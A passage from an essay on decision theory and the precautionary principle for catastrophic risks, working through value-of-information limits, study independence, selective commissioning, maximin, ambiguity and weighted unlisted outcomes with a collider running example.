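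Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes the study is free and the same acts will be available afterwards on the same terms. Delay therefore counts against further study, sometimes heavily. The proof also assumes that the study doesn't change the danger. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, and lights it to make sure. Virologists who made a pathogen more transmissible to find out how dangerous it could become would similarly alter what they were testing.

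The decision-maker must also have a single probability for each state and maximise expected value. Free evidence can harm someone who has only a range of probabilities, and can look unattractive to someone who gives extra weight to avoiding risk.

A further assumption is that the decision-maker knows she will revise her probabilities correctly after the study and then choose the best act. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, doubt that this holds for companies deciding whether to deploy AI systems. Time pressure reduces scrutiny, and AI can now write safety documents that look coherent but that nobody involved understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show that they can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument, and use it to make predictions. They designed tests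 of these abilities for a fictional robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone.

Finally, the possible results must not overlap, and she must know which one she has received. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives an example in which these conditions fail. A clock has one hand, no numerals and 60 possible positions, and an observer can read it only to within one position either way. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she would rightly buy neither. If the hand is at 53, she can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand was. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether this correctly describes what she learns. A safety study that reports a definite finding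 avoids the problem, but a vague impression that the experts are relaxed may not.

### A second study in the running example

Suppose a second study had a 99 per cent chance of finding any flaw in the first report and would never raise a false alarm. If it finds a flaw, the risk is one in a thousand and she refuses. If it finds none, the remaining chance of a flaw is about one in 100,000, the risk falls to about 11 in a billion, and going ahead is worth 0.99. A clean result is overwhelmingly likely, so the study raises the expected value of her decision from 0 to about 0.99.

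A study that reused the first report's model and data would share many of its blind spots. If it could detect only 10 per cent of flaws, a clean result would lower the risk from just over one in a million to about nine in ten million, barely below break-even. The study would be worth about 0.10, a tenth as much as the other study, even though both might reach the same reassuring conclusion.

These values also depend on how likely a flaw was to begin with:

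| Chance of a flaw in the first report | Best choice without a second study | Worth of a study that finds 99% of flaws | Worth of a study that finds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 in 100,000 | Go ahead (+0.94) | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Refuse (0) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 100 | Refuse (0) | 0.89 | 0 |

In the top row she would go ahead without a study, so a study helps only if it finds a flaw, which is unlikely. In the bottom row the weaker study has no value because she would refuse whatever it found. False alarms also lower a study's value. If the stronger study wrongly found a flaw in one sound report in ten, its value in the middle row would fall from 0.99 to 0.89.

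Applying the rule to one study at a time can lead analysts to reject studies that are worth doing together. In the bottom row, suppose two studies are available and each independently finds 90 per cent of flaws. After one clean result the risk is still slightly above break-even, so either study alone is worth nothing. Together they find 99 per cent of flaws and are worth 0.89. Someone who valued them separately would commission neither. The analysts' rule therefore has to apply to whole programmes of study, including whatever might follow the first result.

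### What makes studies independent

Ord and colleagues think the most effective way to remove many errors is to have other people repeat the work. Repetition works well against slips in calculation, but less well when everyone uses the same method. For more than 30 years, biologists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46, and new counts did not correct the mistake.

Two studies are independent here if the second is no more likely to miss a flaw because the first missed it. If each misses 10 per cent of flaws, two independent studies both miss only 1 per cent, whereas a second study that misses the same flaws as the first adds nothing. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) lets independent pieces of evidence about a claim accumulate but only averages dependent ones. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance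 2.0 Arguments*, likewise use different calculations for different degrees of independence among the parts of a safety argument, but someone still has to judge how independent the parts are.

The best way to keep a single mistake from defeating two arguments is to base them on different theories and observations. Giddings and Mangano did this when they added evidence from white dwarfs to the theory that black holes evaporate. A useful check of whether two studies are independent is to look for one error that would invalidate both. If a critic can easily name one, the studies are not independent.

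Using separate teams also helps. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, by Bloomfield and Littlewood, points out that people have long relied on the principle that two heads are better than one. But the experiment in which separate programmers made the same mistakes shows that working separately does not guarantee different mistakes. *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) goes further and calls claims that separately built versions fail independently "not believable". The figure of 1 per cent for two studies is therefore a best case.

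The opposing team that Ord and colleagues propose would probably examine steps that people who expect safety would pass over, because its aim differs from the first team's. But a team of physicists would struggle to find a mistake that all physicists make, even if it could readily find a reaction missing from a colleague's model.

A long run of agreement can also be a sign of a shared mistake. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion, because even competent studies should sometimes disagree. Suppose each competent study has a one-in-ten chance of raising a false alarm about a sound argument, and there is a 1 per cent chance that all the studies share a fault that makes them approve anything. Twenty clean results in a row would then raise the chance of a shared fault to about 8 per cent, and 50 would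 raise it to about 66 per cent.

### The lowest risk that analysis can establish

There may be flaws that no study could detect before the decision. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that such a flaw exists and, if it exists, a one in 1,000 chance that it causes a catastrophe. The risk from the flaw is then one in ten million. Even if a perfect programme of study removed every other source of risk, this one would remain, so nobody could show that the total risk is below one in ten million.

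In the running example, a remaining risk of one in ten million is low enough that further study can justify going ahead if the loss is 1,000,000. The risk takes 0.1 off the expected value, so going ahead can still be worth about 0.9. If the loss is 100,000,000, the break-even probability is about one in 100 million, ten times lower than the risk that study cannot remove. Going ahead is then worth about −9, even if every useful study finds no sign of danger.

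This comparison is the central test of whether analysis can settle the matter. Write *u* for the chance of a flaw that no available study can find, and *c* for the chance of catastrophe if there is one. Analysis can justify going ahead only if

*u* × *c* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

When the inequality fails, the decision-maker should stop under the analysts' own rule. No result from further studies would lead her to go ahead with the experiment, so the studies are worth nothing and she should refuse. She may still have good reason to redesign the experiment, since a safer design could lower *c*.

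Gunn and colleagues found a similar limit in cryptography. Cryptographers test many times whether a large number is prime, and calculate that the chance of error has become tiny. But repeating the test reduces only the errors that vary from one run to the next. When Gunn and colleagues allowed for a small chance of systemic failure, they found that some published analyses had underestimated the rate of undetected errors by a factor of as much as 2⁸⁰, or about a million billion billion.

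An optimist can object that *u* falls over time, since a later generation easily found the radioactive heating missing from Lord Kelvin's estimate. That is a reason to wait for new science where delay does little harm, but it doesn't suggest that another review this year would achieve much. She can also object that one in 10,000 is an invented number, as is any other value. A study can measure how many planted errors a team of reviewers finds, but it cannot count the errors that all reviewers miss. Suppose one adviser puts *u* × *c* at one in ten million and another at one in ten billion. With a loss of 1,000,000, both would accept that clean studies justify going ahead. With a loss of 100,000,000, they would disagree, and no study available to them would resolve the disagreement.

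### Repeated commissioning and interested assessors

A sponsor who wants to go ahead might keep commissioning studies until one reassures them. An honest reader has some protection against this. Skyrms shows that nobody can expect an inquiry "designed to generate good news" to lower their estimate of a risk on average, because a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have afterwards. The 99 per cent study, for example, has a 99.9 per cent chance of lowering the estimated risk to about 11 in a billion and a 0.1 per cent chance of raising it to one in a thousand. The weighted average is just over one in a million, which is where she started.

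Further studies give a decision-maker little protection against a flawed report if she sees only those the sponsor chooses to show her. Suppose the report is flawed and each new study has a 1 per cent chance of missing the flaw. A sponsor who can commission up to 100 independent studies has a 63 per cent chance of obtaining at least one that misses it. If she knows he would keep commissioning studies until one came back clean, a clean study removes only 37 per cent of her doubt, rather than the 99 per cent it would remove if it were the only study commissioned. With 1,000 studies, it would remove almost none. Opponents of the report can also publicise only the results that suit them. If each study has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, 22 studies give them a 90 per cent chance of at least one to publicise.

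The remedy is to require sponsors to register each study before it begins and publish it whatever it finds, so that the decision-maker can count the failures as well as the successes. A flaw that one study has demonstrated still exists even if other studies missed it, so she should check whether the demonstration is correct rather than count how many studies found the flaw.

Even assessors who hide nothing may have a stake in the result. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, a tendency to reach the desired answer, which has affected many famous scientists. They think it likely on both sides of a safety dispute, since advocates hope to find safety and protesters hope to find danger. In the running example, an assessor who found 99 per cent of flaws but explained away half of them would in effect find 49.5 per cent. The study would be worth about 0.49 to a reader who knew about the bias.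 A reader who took it at face value would go ahead with more confidence than the study justified.

Engineers can reduce this bias by looking for hazards first. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) recommends basing the argument for safety on earlier analyses that were meant to show that there are hazards. An engineer who has to list every way a component can fail has less opportunity to assume that it works. However, an assessor whose next contract depends on the sponsor has the same incentive to favor the sponsor under either method.

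### Outcomes nobody has listed

Good's sums include only the states that the decision-maker has thought of. *Value of information four examples*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, calls this a "small world" assumption, meaning that the model is complete and unbiased. A study cannot change the probability of an outcome that the model omits.

Skyrms provides part of an answer by proving a version of the theorem in which nobody needs to describe in advance what the study might find, or even what kind of experience it will be. The decision-maker need only trust the process, meaning that she would now accept whatever probabilities it leads her to. So an open-ended search can be worth doing even if its findings are a complete surprise. But his proof starts from a fixed list of states and acts, so it covers unexpected evidence better than unexpected catastrophes.

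She can also add a column headed "something else" and give it a probability. The chance of catastrophe from that column then counts as part of the risk that no study can remove, and the same test applies. Studies may still reduce that chance by finding new outcomes, which she can move to their own columns. Each discovery also shows that the earlier list was incomplete, so finding several in quick succession is a reason to raise the probability of "something else".

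In ordinary engineering, accidents reveal what earlier risk analyses missed. On 19 September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider damaged a section of the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, reports that the flow of helium far exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers revised the analysis and changed the protection systems, and Sakharov treats the episode as an example of how safety knowledge grows. It also shows that specialists can foresee a type of accident and still badly misjudge its worst case. After an irreversible catastrophe, nobody would be able to revise the analysis.

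### How long to analyse

Always accepting free evidence can lead to never deciding. Skyrms imagines someone who can always get more free information and put off the choice a little longer. At each step, the theorem implies that she should look once more. If she does so every time, she never acts and receives nothing. The theorem compares deciding now with deciding after a study, so it does not apply to a plan that never reaches a decision.

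Most real inquiries stop because continuing would take too much time or money, but this reason leads to a regress. To know whether a study is worth doing, a decision-maker has to analyse the study. That analysis also takes time and money, so she may need to analyse whether it is worth doing too. A similar problem affects confidence. Ord and colleagues observe that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, because that would take another argument at a higher level.

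Decision analysts reply that the higher levels rarely need much precision. Howard's clairvoyant gives a quick upper limit: the decision-maker can reject any study that costs more than perfect knowledge would be worth. Matheson values further analysis and computation in the same way, in a paper that he and Howard reprint. Each additional study also adds less than the one before. In the running example, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the first independent study that finds 90 per cent of flaws is worth 0.90, the second adds 0.09 and the third adds 0.009. If each costs 0.02, the best plan is to do two. Doing three would be worse by about 0.01, and doing only one would be worse by about 0.07. If she is choosing between these three plans, it can't be worth spending more than 0.07 to work out which is best.

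The reply depends on her knowing roughly how good the studies are. If she suspects that they share a blind spot but doesn't know how large it is, her estimate of what the next study would add may be wrong by a factor of ten, as it was for the studies worth 0.99 and 0.10.

Skyrms recommends judging strategies of deliberation as wholes, and suggests a time limit with a default choice if the decision-maker is still undecided when it expires. For a collider, the obvious default is to leave it switched off. The decision-maker has to choose the limit by judgement, before knowing what the studies will find, and then keep to it even when someone proposes another study.

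## The case for precaution

A decision-maker needs a default both while studies are under way and when her time limit on analysis expires. Advocates of precaution would hold back or add safeguards by default. They disagree about how much evidence of danger should trigger this response and what further evidence could end it.

### The official versions

At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment from threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and issued a stronger statement. They called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm was serious or the measures were cost-effective. They also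 placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. The economists Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, regard the Wingspread wording as fairly representative of the many versions.

In 2000 the European Commission set out how it would apply the precautionary principle. Officials were to keep measures proportionate to the level of protection they wanted and consistent with earlier measures in similar cases. They were also to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and to review each measure as new data arrived. They could make a manufacturer responsible for producing the missing evidence.

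The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that all versions of the principle have three parts. The damage condition specifies which kind of harm matters, the knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be that an activity would cause it, and the remedy specifies what to do. At Rio, for example, governments required a threat of serious or irreversible damage, accepted evidence short of certainty, and named cost-effective measures as the remedy.

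The choice of wording affects what further study can achieve. Under the Rio wording, scientists can go on studying a danger, but nobody may use their unfinished work as a reason to delay protection. This restriction has some practical value because officials do treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Under the American guidance of 2003, for example, agencies were supposed to consider more research before making a rule. Critics still call the restriction trivial because, they argue, no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions.

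Under the Wingspread wording, the activity has to wait until the proponent has shown that it is safe. No number of trials without harm can prove complete safety, so this burden of proof amounts to a ban unless a regulator also sets a standard of proof, such as showing that the risk is below the break-even probability.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

Philosophers have looked for more exact rules. One candidate is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a list of outcomes but no probabilities. In the running example, the worst outcome of going ahead is a loss of 1,000,000 and the worst outcome of refusing is 0, so the decision-maker refuses. She would also refuse if the gain were a billion instead of 1. Farber calls maximin a blunt tool for this reason, particularly where precaution means giving up large benefits.

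Stephen Gardiner argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the rule is reasonable under conditions he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker must either lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to discount the ones she has. She must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes she cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that wild speculation doesn't trigger the rule.

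The running example easily meets the conditions about gains and losses. It is less clear whether she has good reason to discount the reported probability of one in a billion, and whether the catastrophe is realistic. A study could help with both questions, and a probability she had reason to trust would remove the case for maximin. But Gardiner's last condition, that the catastrophe be realistic, is awkward because calling an outcome realistic already involves roughly judging how probable it is.

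The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, has proposed a version that applies only to catastrophes. Farber describes three forms of it. In the mildest, regulators must take account of even very unlikely catastrophes, as anyone who calculates expected value already does. A stricter form adds a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. In the running example, a regulator might require the risk to be no more than a tenth of the break-even level, or about one in ten million. A report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would fail that test, while one whose chance of a flaw matched the raw retraction rate would pass, with a risk of about 6.4 in 100 million. In the most aggressive form, regulators identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Farber notes that Sunstein has more recently endorsed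 maximin for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards to keep its use sensible.

Daniel Steel set a different trigger in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version in which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe. A study showing that the mechanism is implausible would lift the restriction, but one that only lowers an estimate of the probability might not.

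Steel also requires proportionality, meaning that the precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the threat. He divides this requirement into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the consistent precaution with the least harmful side effects.

### The argument from bad surprises

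Maximin and expected value both depend on the list of possible outcomes, and Grant and Quiggin argue for precaution because that list may be incomplete. They imagine a decision-maker considering a project with a benefit, a modest hazard, and possibly a severe hazard she hasn't thought of. A study would reveal the severe hazard if it existed, but by the analysts' rule she should not pay for one, because no result she can foresee would change her choice. She therefore approves the project, and if the severe hazard exists, she learns of it only when it causes harm.

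A decision-maker cannot add a severe hazard to her model if she does not know what it is. But she may remember earlier decisions in which something she had not considered happened, and infer that her current list of possibilities has gaps too. Grant and Quiggin argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will make the less understood option look better than it is. They see precaution as a rule of thumb that corrects for this bias by excluding some options before she calculates expected value. They acknowledge that she cannot use her own model to justify the rule, because in that model excluding options can never raise expected value and may lower it.

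The argument relies on the claim that surprises are usually harmful. Boyer-Kassem repeats some examples from the literature, including the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people. These cases show that severe harms can go unforeseen, but not that most surprises are harmful, because nobody compiled them by counting all the surprises, good and bad, that followed new technologies. The claim is more plausible for a large disturbance of a system that people depend on, such as the atmosphere, than for new technologies in general.

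Grant and Quiggin first consider a strong form of the principle, which excludes any strategy open to unfavourable surprises if a secure alternative exists. This form excludes even the study. Suppose the study in the running example lowers the payoff by 0.02. If it uncovers a severe hazard, the decision-maker refuses and ends up with −0.02, when refusing at once would have given her 0. Grant and Quiggin find it "somewhat perverse" for a cautious person to avoid learning about a danger.

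Their modified form allows a risky strategy if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. Here she can study first and go ahead only if the study finds nothing. She gains 0.98 if there is no surprise and loses 0.02 if there is one. They prove that the modified form does better than the strong form if a surprise is less likely than not. With these numbers, it does better as long as the chance of a surprise is below 98 per cent.

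Their proof assumes that the study always reveals the hazard. Real studies can miss hazards, and if hers does, she will go ahead and be exposed to it. The fallback therefore protects her only against surprises she discovers in time. A pilot project too small to cause a catastrophe would protect her better, because it limits the loss even if nobody foresees the danger. But an irreversible step, such as a first experiment at a new energy, may have no smaller version to try.

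Grant and Quiggin also use their model to explain the burden of proof. Suppose that a company proposes a project, receives the benefit, and leaves the public to bear any damage. If the regulator approves projects unless someone has shown them to be dangerous, the company has no reason to pay for a study, because a study could only give the regulator grounds to refuse. If the regulator rejects every project submitted without a study, the company may pay for one to have a chance of approval. Requiring a study thus produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. The company has a stake in the result, though, so the regulator would still need to see every study the company commissioned.

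### Giving the unlisted outcome a weight

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) formalize the argument from surprises. Decision theorists normally treat each state of the world as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. They also give a weight to a residual state, which covers everything that nobody has described. The weights need not add up to 1, so a decision-maker can raise the weight of the residual state without lowering any other.

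Nobody can know how each option would turn out in a state that nobody has described. Earlier economists suggested putting a probability distribution on the results. Dominitz and Manski assume only that the difference between the options lies within certain bounds. Write *D* for the weighted advantage of going ahead over the listed outcomes, and *μ* for the weight of the unlisted outcome. Suppose that in the unlisted outcome, going ahead turns out worse than refusing by at least *k* and at most *K*. Someone who maximises the weighted sum should then

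go ahead if *D* ≥ *μK*, and refuse if *D* ≤ *μk*.

Between these limits the weighted sum does not rank the options.

In the running example, if the reported probabilities serve as weights for the listed outcomes, *D* is about 1 (0.999). Suppose the unlisted outcome would make going ahead worse by between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The decision-maker should refuse if the unlisted outcome's weight is above about 0.001 and go ahead if it is below about one in a million. The formula does not determine the choice for weights within this thousandfold range.

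Dominitz and Manski also apply a weighted form of minimax regret, in which a person chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Refusing could fall short by 1, the gain she would miss, while going ahead could fall short by up to 1,000,000 in the unlisted outcome, multiplied by that outcome's weight. She therefore refuses once the weight exceeds one in a million.

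| Weight of the unlisted outcome | Choice by weighted sum | Choice by weighted regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 1 in 100,000 | No ranking | Refuse |
| 1 in 100 | Refuse | Refuse |

Maximin does not combine well with weights. Dominitz and Manski show that if every outcome is a gain, giving states zero weight can make all the options look equally good. They also show that raising a state's weight can lead someone to switch away from the option that is best in that state. They therefore set weighted maximin aside.

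Studying the known danger does almost nothing to settle a choice like this. Even proof that the listed catastrophe was impossible would only raise *D* from 0.999 to 1. To change the decision, she would need a reason to give the unlisted outcome less weight, or a safeguard that reduced the largest loss it could cause. For example, cutting that loss from 1,000,000 to 10,000 would let her go ahead as long as the weight was no more than about one in 10,000.

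The formula still needs a value for *μ*, and Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to supply one. They plan to ask real decision-makers for their weights. They also insist that weights are not probabilities, but the difference is slight in the weighted sum, because anyone can rescale a finite list of weights to add up to 1. In that case, the method's contribution is to avoid inventing a precise loss for an outcome that nobody can describe.

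### When refusing is dangerous too

Refusing a risky activity often carries risks of its own. Grant and Quiggin quote Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle, read strictly, is paralysing because every course of action carries some risk, so it ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and virologists who abandon experiments on dangerous pathogens may fail to develop a vaccine. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing down AI research would help to prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in the lives of millions.

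In Dominitz and Manski's formula, suppose that going ahead might turn out 1,000 better than refusing in the unlisted outcome, perhaps because the project would have protected people from some other danger. The lower bound *k* is then −1,000, and no weight on that outcome is large enough for the weighted sum to favour refusal. With a weight above one in a million, the options are still unranked. The regret rule would still favour refusal above that weight, because going ahead could turn out worse than refusing by far more than 1,000. Advocates of precaution thus need a reason to think that the worst surprises would come mainly from going ahead.

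Grant and Quiggin avoid paralysis by limiting their principle to decisions with a secure option, one that is not open to surprises. Leaving a collider switched off is close to a secure option. Climate policy does not have one. Dominitz and Manski suggest that rapid cuts in emissions may be the safer choice, since warming could exceed the forecasts of every existing model. But very rapid cuts might also bring surprises, and people would have to weigh those against the surprises from warming.

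Steel's consistency requirement offers another way out. Suppose someone proposes to stop burning fossil fuels within a month. This could plausibly cause a catastrophe, because farming and food transport depend on those fuels. The principle would then count against the proposal as well as for it, so the proposal fails the test. A carbon tax that rises over decades would probably pass. People can describe plausible routes to a pandemic both from doing pathogen research and from not doing it, so a ban might fail the test while tighter laboratory safeguards might pass.

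The consistency requirement rules out some precautions and may rule out all of them. If every available step could plausibly lead to catastrophe, Steel's principle does not select one, and neither does Gardiner's version of maximin, which requires a cautious option that people can accept. The decision-maker then has to compare how likely or how severe the catastrophes are.

### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that the principle conflicts with reasonable requirements on any decision rule, even without dangers on both sides. He looked for a version so weak that every advocate would have to accept it. Under this version, when two options each have a non-negligible chance of leading to an equally bad fatal outcome, people should prefer the less risky option if the other is sufficiently more likely to lead to that outcome.

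He combined this with three requirements. People must be able to rank all their options consistently. They must not prefer one option to another that is at least as good in every state of the world. The third and most important, which he called the Archimedean condition, is that if someone's ordinary prospects get slightly worse, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it.

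Suppose one drug relieves symptoms a little less well than another but kills fewer patients. The Archimedean condition implies that the two drugs are equally good at some non-negligible difference in death rates. The precautionary rule implies that the drug that kills fewer patients is better at every non-negligible difference, so the condition and the rule contradict each other.

Boyer-Kassem accepted Peterson's logic but rejected his premises. He objected that Peterson's requirements presuppose a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many advocates think precaution matters most when nobody can write one. He also argued that the Archimedean condition begs the question, because it assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for even the worst outcomes, and the point of the principle is that some outcomes are too bad for that.

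Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection was that Peterson's version is based only on the most likely way each option could prove fatal. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To put numbers on his example, suppose one repair would kill the team in a single situation with a 10 per cent chance, and the other would kill them in any of eight situations, each with a chance of about 4 per cent. Peterson's version compares 10 per cent with 4 per cent and favours the second repair. No cautious person would choose that repair, because its total chance of killing the team is about 32 per cent.

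Peterson maintained in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer each objection, but granted that the idea behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem concluded in a second reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), that someone who accepts precaution is only "being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". On his reading, the theorem shows where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis.

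Stewart has since made that departure harder to dismiss. He proves that a similar conflict arises without assuming that people can compare the value of every pair of outcomes or the likelihood of every pair of events. His version of the precautionary rule uses the total chance of the fatal outcome, so it gives the right answer for the leaking plant. He also replaces the Archimedean condition, assuming only that there is at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes where one option is sufficiently more likely to be fatal but still acceptable. Stewart doubts, however, that the principle has any interesting use without at least a provisional list of outcomes.

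Boyer-Kassem is right that a person can refuse all such trades without contradiction. But few people refuse them all when the fatal outcome is an ordinary death. Patients accept operations that carry a small risk of death to relieve pain that would not kill them. Peterson's and Stewart's results therefore count strongly against an exceptionless rule about fatal outcomes in general. They count less against a rule about human extinction, because someone could consistently hold that no improvement in ordinary life justifies a non-negligible increase in the risk of extinction.

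### Where to draw the line

Such a rule needs a threshold below which a chance counts as negligible, since otherwise the faintest possibility of disaster would decide every choice. Suppose a regulator in the running example ignores risks below one in a billion and forbids anything riskier. The regulator would allow a project with a risk of 0.9 in a billion and forbid one with a risk of 1.1 in a billion, although their expected values, about 0.9991 and 0.9989, are almost the same. A sponsor could also divide a large project into 1,000 parts, each with a risk of 0.5 in a billion. Every part would pass, although the total risk would be about one in two million.

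Proportionality eases the first problem, because a slightly greater risk then calls for slightly stronger safeguards instead of a sudden ban. Regulators can prevent the second by assessing whole programmes rather than single projects. But thresholds also cause difficulty for anyone who wants to allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any such trade-offs.

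Some advocates apply the precautionary principle according to the scale of the possible harm. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reserve it for risks of global harm. They would severely limit genetically modified crops but would not apply the principle to nuclear energy, where they consider the possible harm more limited and better understood. This makes the principle much less sweeping, but people who accept the restriction can still disagree about which technologies pose a global risk. For example, someone who saw no plausible way for modified crops to cause global ruin could accept it and still oppose the limits on those crops.

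The versions of the precautionary principle that withstand criticism are narrower than the Wingspread statement. The Rio wording holds up as a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it gives no guidance on when to refuse a risky activity. Gardiner's version of maximin is defensible where the cautious option is tolerable and gives up little, as may be true for a collider. Grant and Quiggin's modified form works where a fallback actually limits the loss. Steel's version can guide a choice if at least one precaution passes his consistency test.

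Two further versions survive Peterson's argument by applying trade-offs and precaution in a fixed order. Stewart would first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability the evidence allows, and then choose among them by a worst-case rule. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected value. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) generalise that model to include ordinary expected value as a special case.

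The order of the steps strongly affects what a study can settle. Suppose the evidence in the running example allows any probability from one in a billion to one in 10,000. Both options survive Stewart's first step, and caution then favours refusing. If a study lowered the top of the range to one in ten million, only going ahead would survive. But if the decision-maker put avoiding catastrophe first and treated no chance as negligible, the same study would not change her choice, because going ahead would still carry some risk of catastrophe and refusing would carry none.

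## Rules that need no single probability

In the running example, risk estimates based on the retraction data range from 6.4 in 100 million to one in 100,000. To calculate an expected value, an analyst has to choose one figure. Some economists, philosophers and policy analysts would keep the whole range and change the decision rule instead. They call it "ambiguity" when the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

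### Ellsberg's urn

Much of the case for using a single probability comes from a theorem in Savage's 1954 textbook. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency requirements acts as if she assigned each event a single probability and maximised expected value, even if she has no data. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people break one of those requirements.

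The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Ellsberg's example. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and a winning bet pays 1.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
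| D | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B, and D to C. If the three colours have probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, someone who maximises expected value and prefers A to B must think that *r* > *b*. If she also prefers D to C, she must think that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so that *b* > *r*. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, but a range of probabilities does if she compares the bets by their lowest chance of winning. She then prefers A to B because their lowest chances are 1/3 and 0, and D to C because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3.

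Supporters of ranges think these preferences are reasonable because a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses may put the chance of heads at one half, but so may someone who knows nothing about a different coin. With ranges, the second person can say the chance lies anywhere between 0 and 1.

Critics such as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people avoid bets with unknown odds because, in ordinary life, anyone who offers such a bet may have rigged it. Some later experiments found Ellsberg's pattern less often than earlier ones had. Even if people do dislike ambiguity, it doesn't follow that they should.

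Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, think reasonable people can disagree about this. They base their own case for ranges on climate science. They plot about 20 published estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, each a full probability distribution, and the estimates differ widely at the high end. The estimates are not independent, because the models behind them share data, and there is no second Earth on which to test which model is best. An economist can merge the distributions into one, but only by adding a judgement that does not come from the data.

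### Choosing across a range

In the running example, suppose the evidence supports any risk from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The lower figure comes from the report, and the higher one is the risk if one in 100 such reports is flawed. The expected value of going ahead is then between about +0.999 and −9, while refusing is worth 0.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 comparing options by their lowest expected value across the range of probabilities. Going ahead scores −9, so the decision-maker refuses. Unlike maximin, this rule lets her go ahead once the top of the range falls below the break-even probability of one in a million, regardless of where the bottom is.

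Heal and Millner call this extreme aversion to ambiguity and ask why the worst probability should get all the weight. A milder rule, adapted from one that Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed for outcomes, mixes the worst and best cases. If the worst case gets a weight of *α*, going ahead is better when

*α* × (−9) + (1 − *α*) × 0.999 > 0,

which requires *α* to be below about a tenth. If the top of the range changes, she goes ahead when it is below about 1/*α* in a million.

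Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, can also be used with a range of probabilities. Her regret at each probability is how far the expected value of her choice falls below that of the best option. Going ahead has a largest regret of 9, at one in 100,000. Refusing has a largest regret of 0.999, at one in a billion, so she refuses. She would go ahead if the top of the range were below about two in a million, because her largest expected loss would then be smaller than the largest expected gain she could miss by refusing. With only these two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as weighting the best and worst cases equally.

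| Rule | Choice with the range above | Goes ahead if the top of the range is below about |
|---|---|---|
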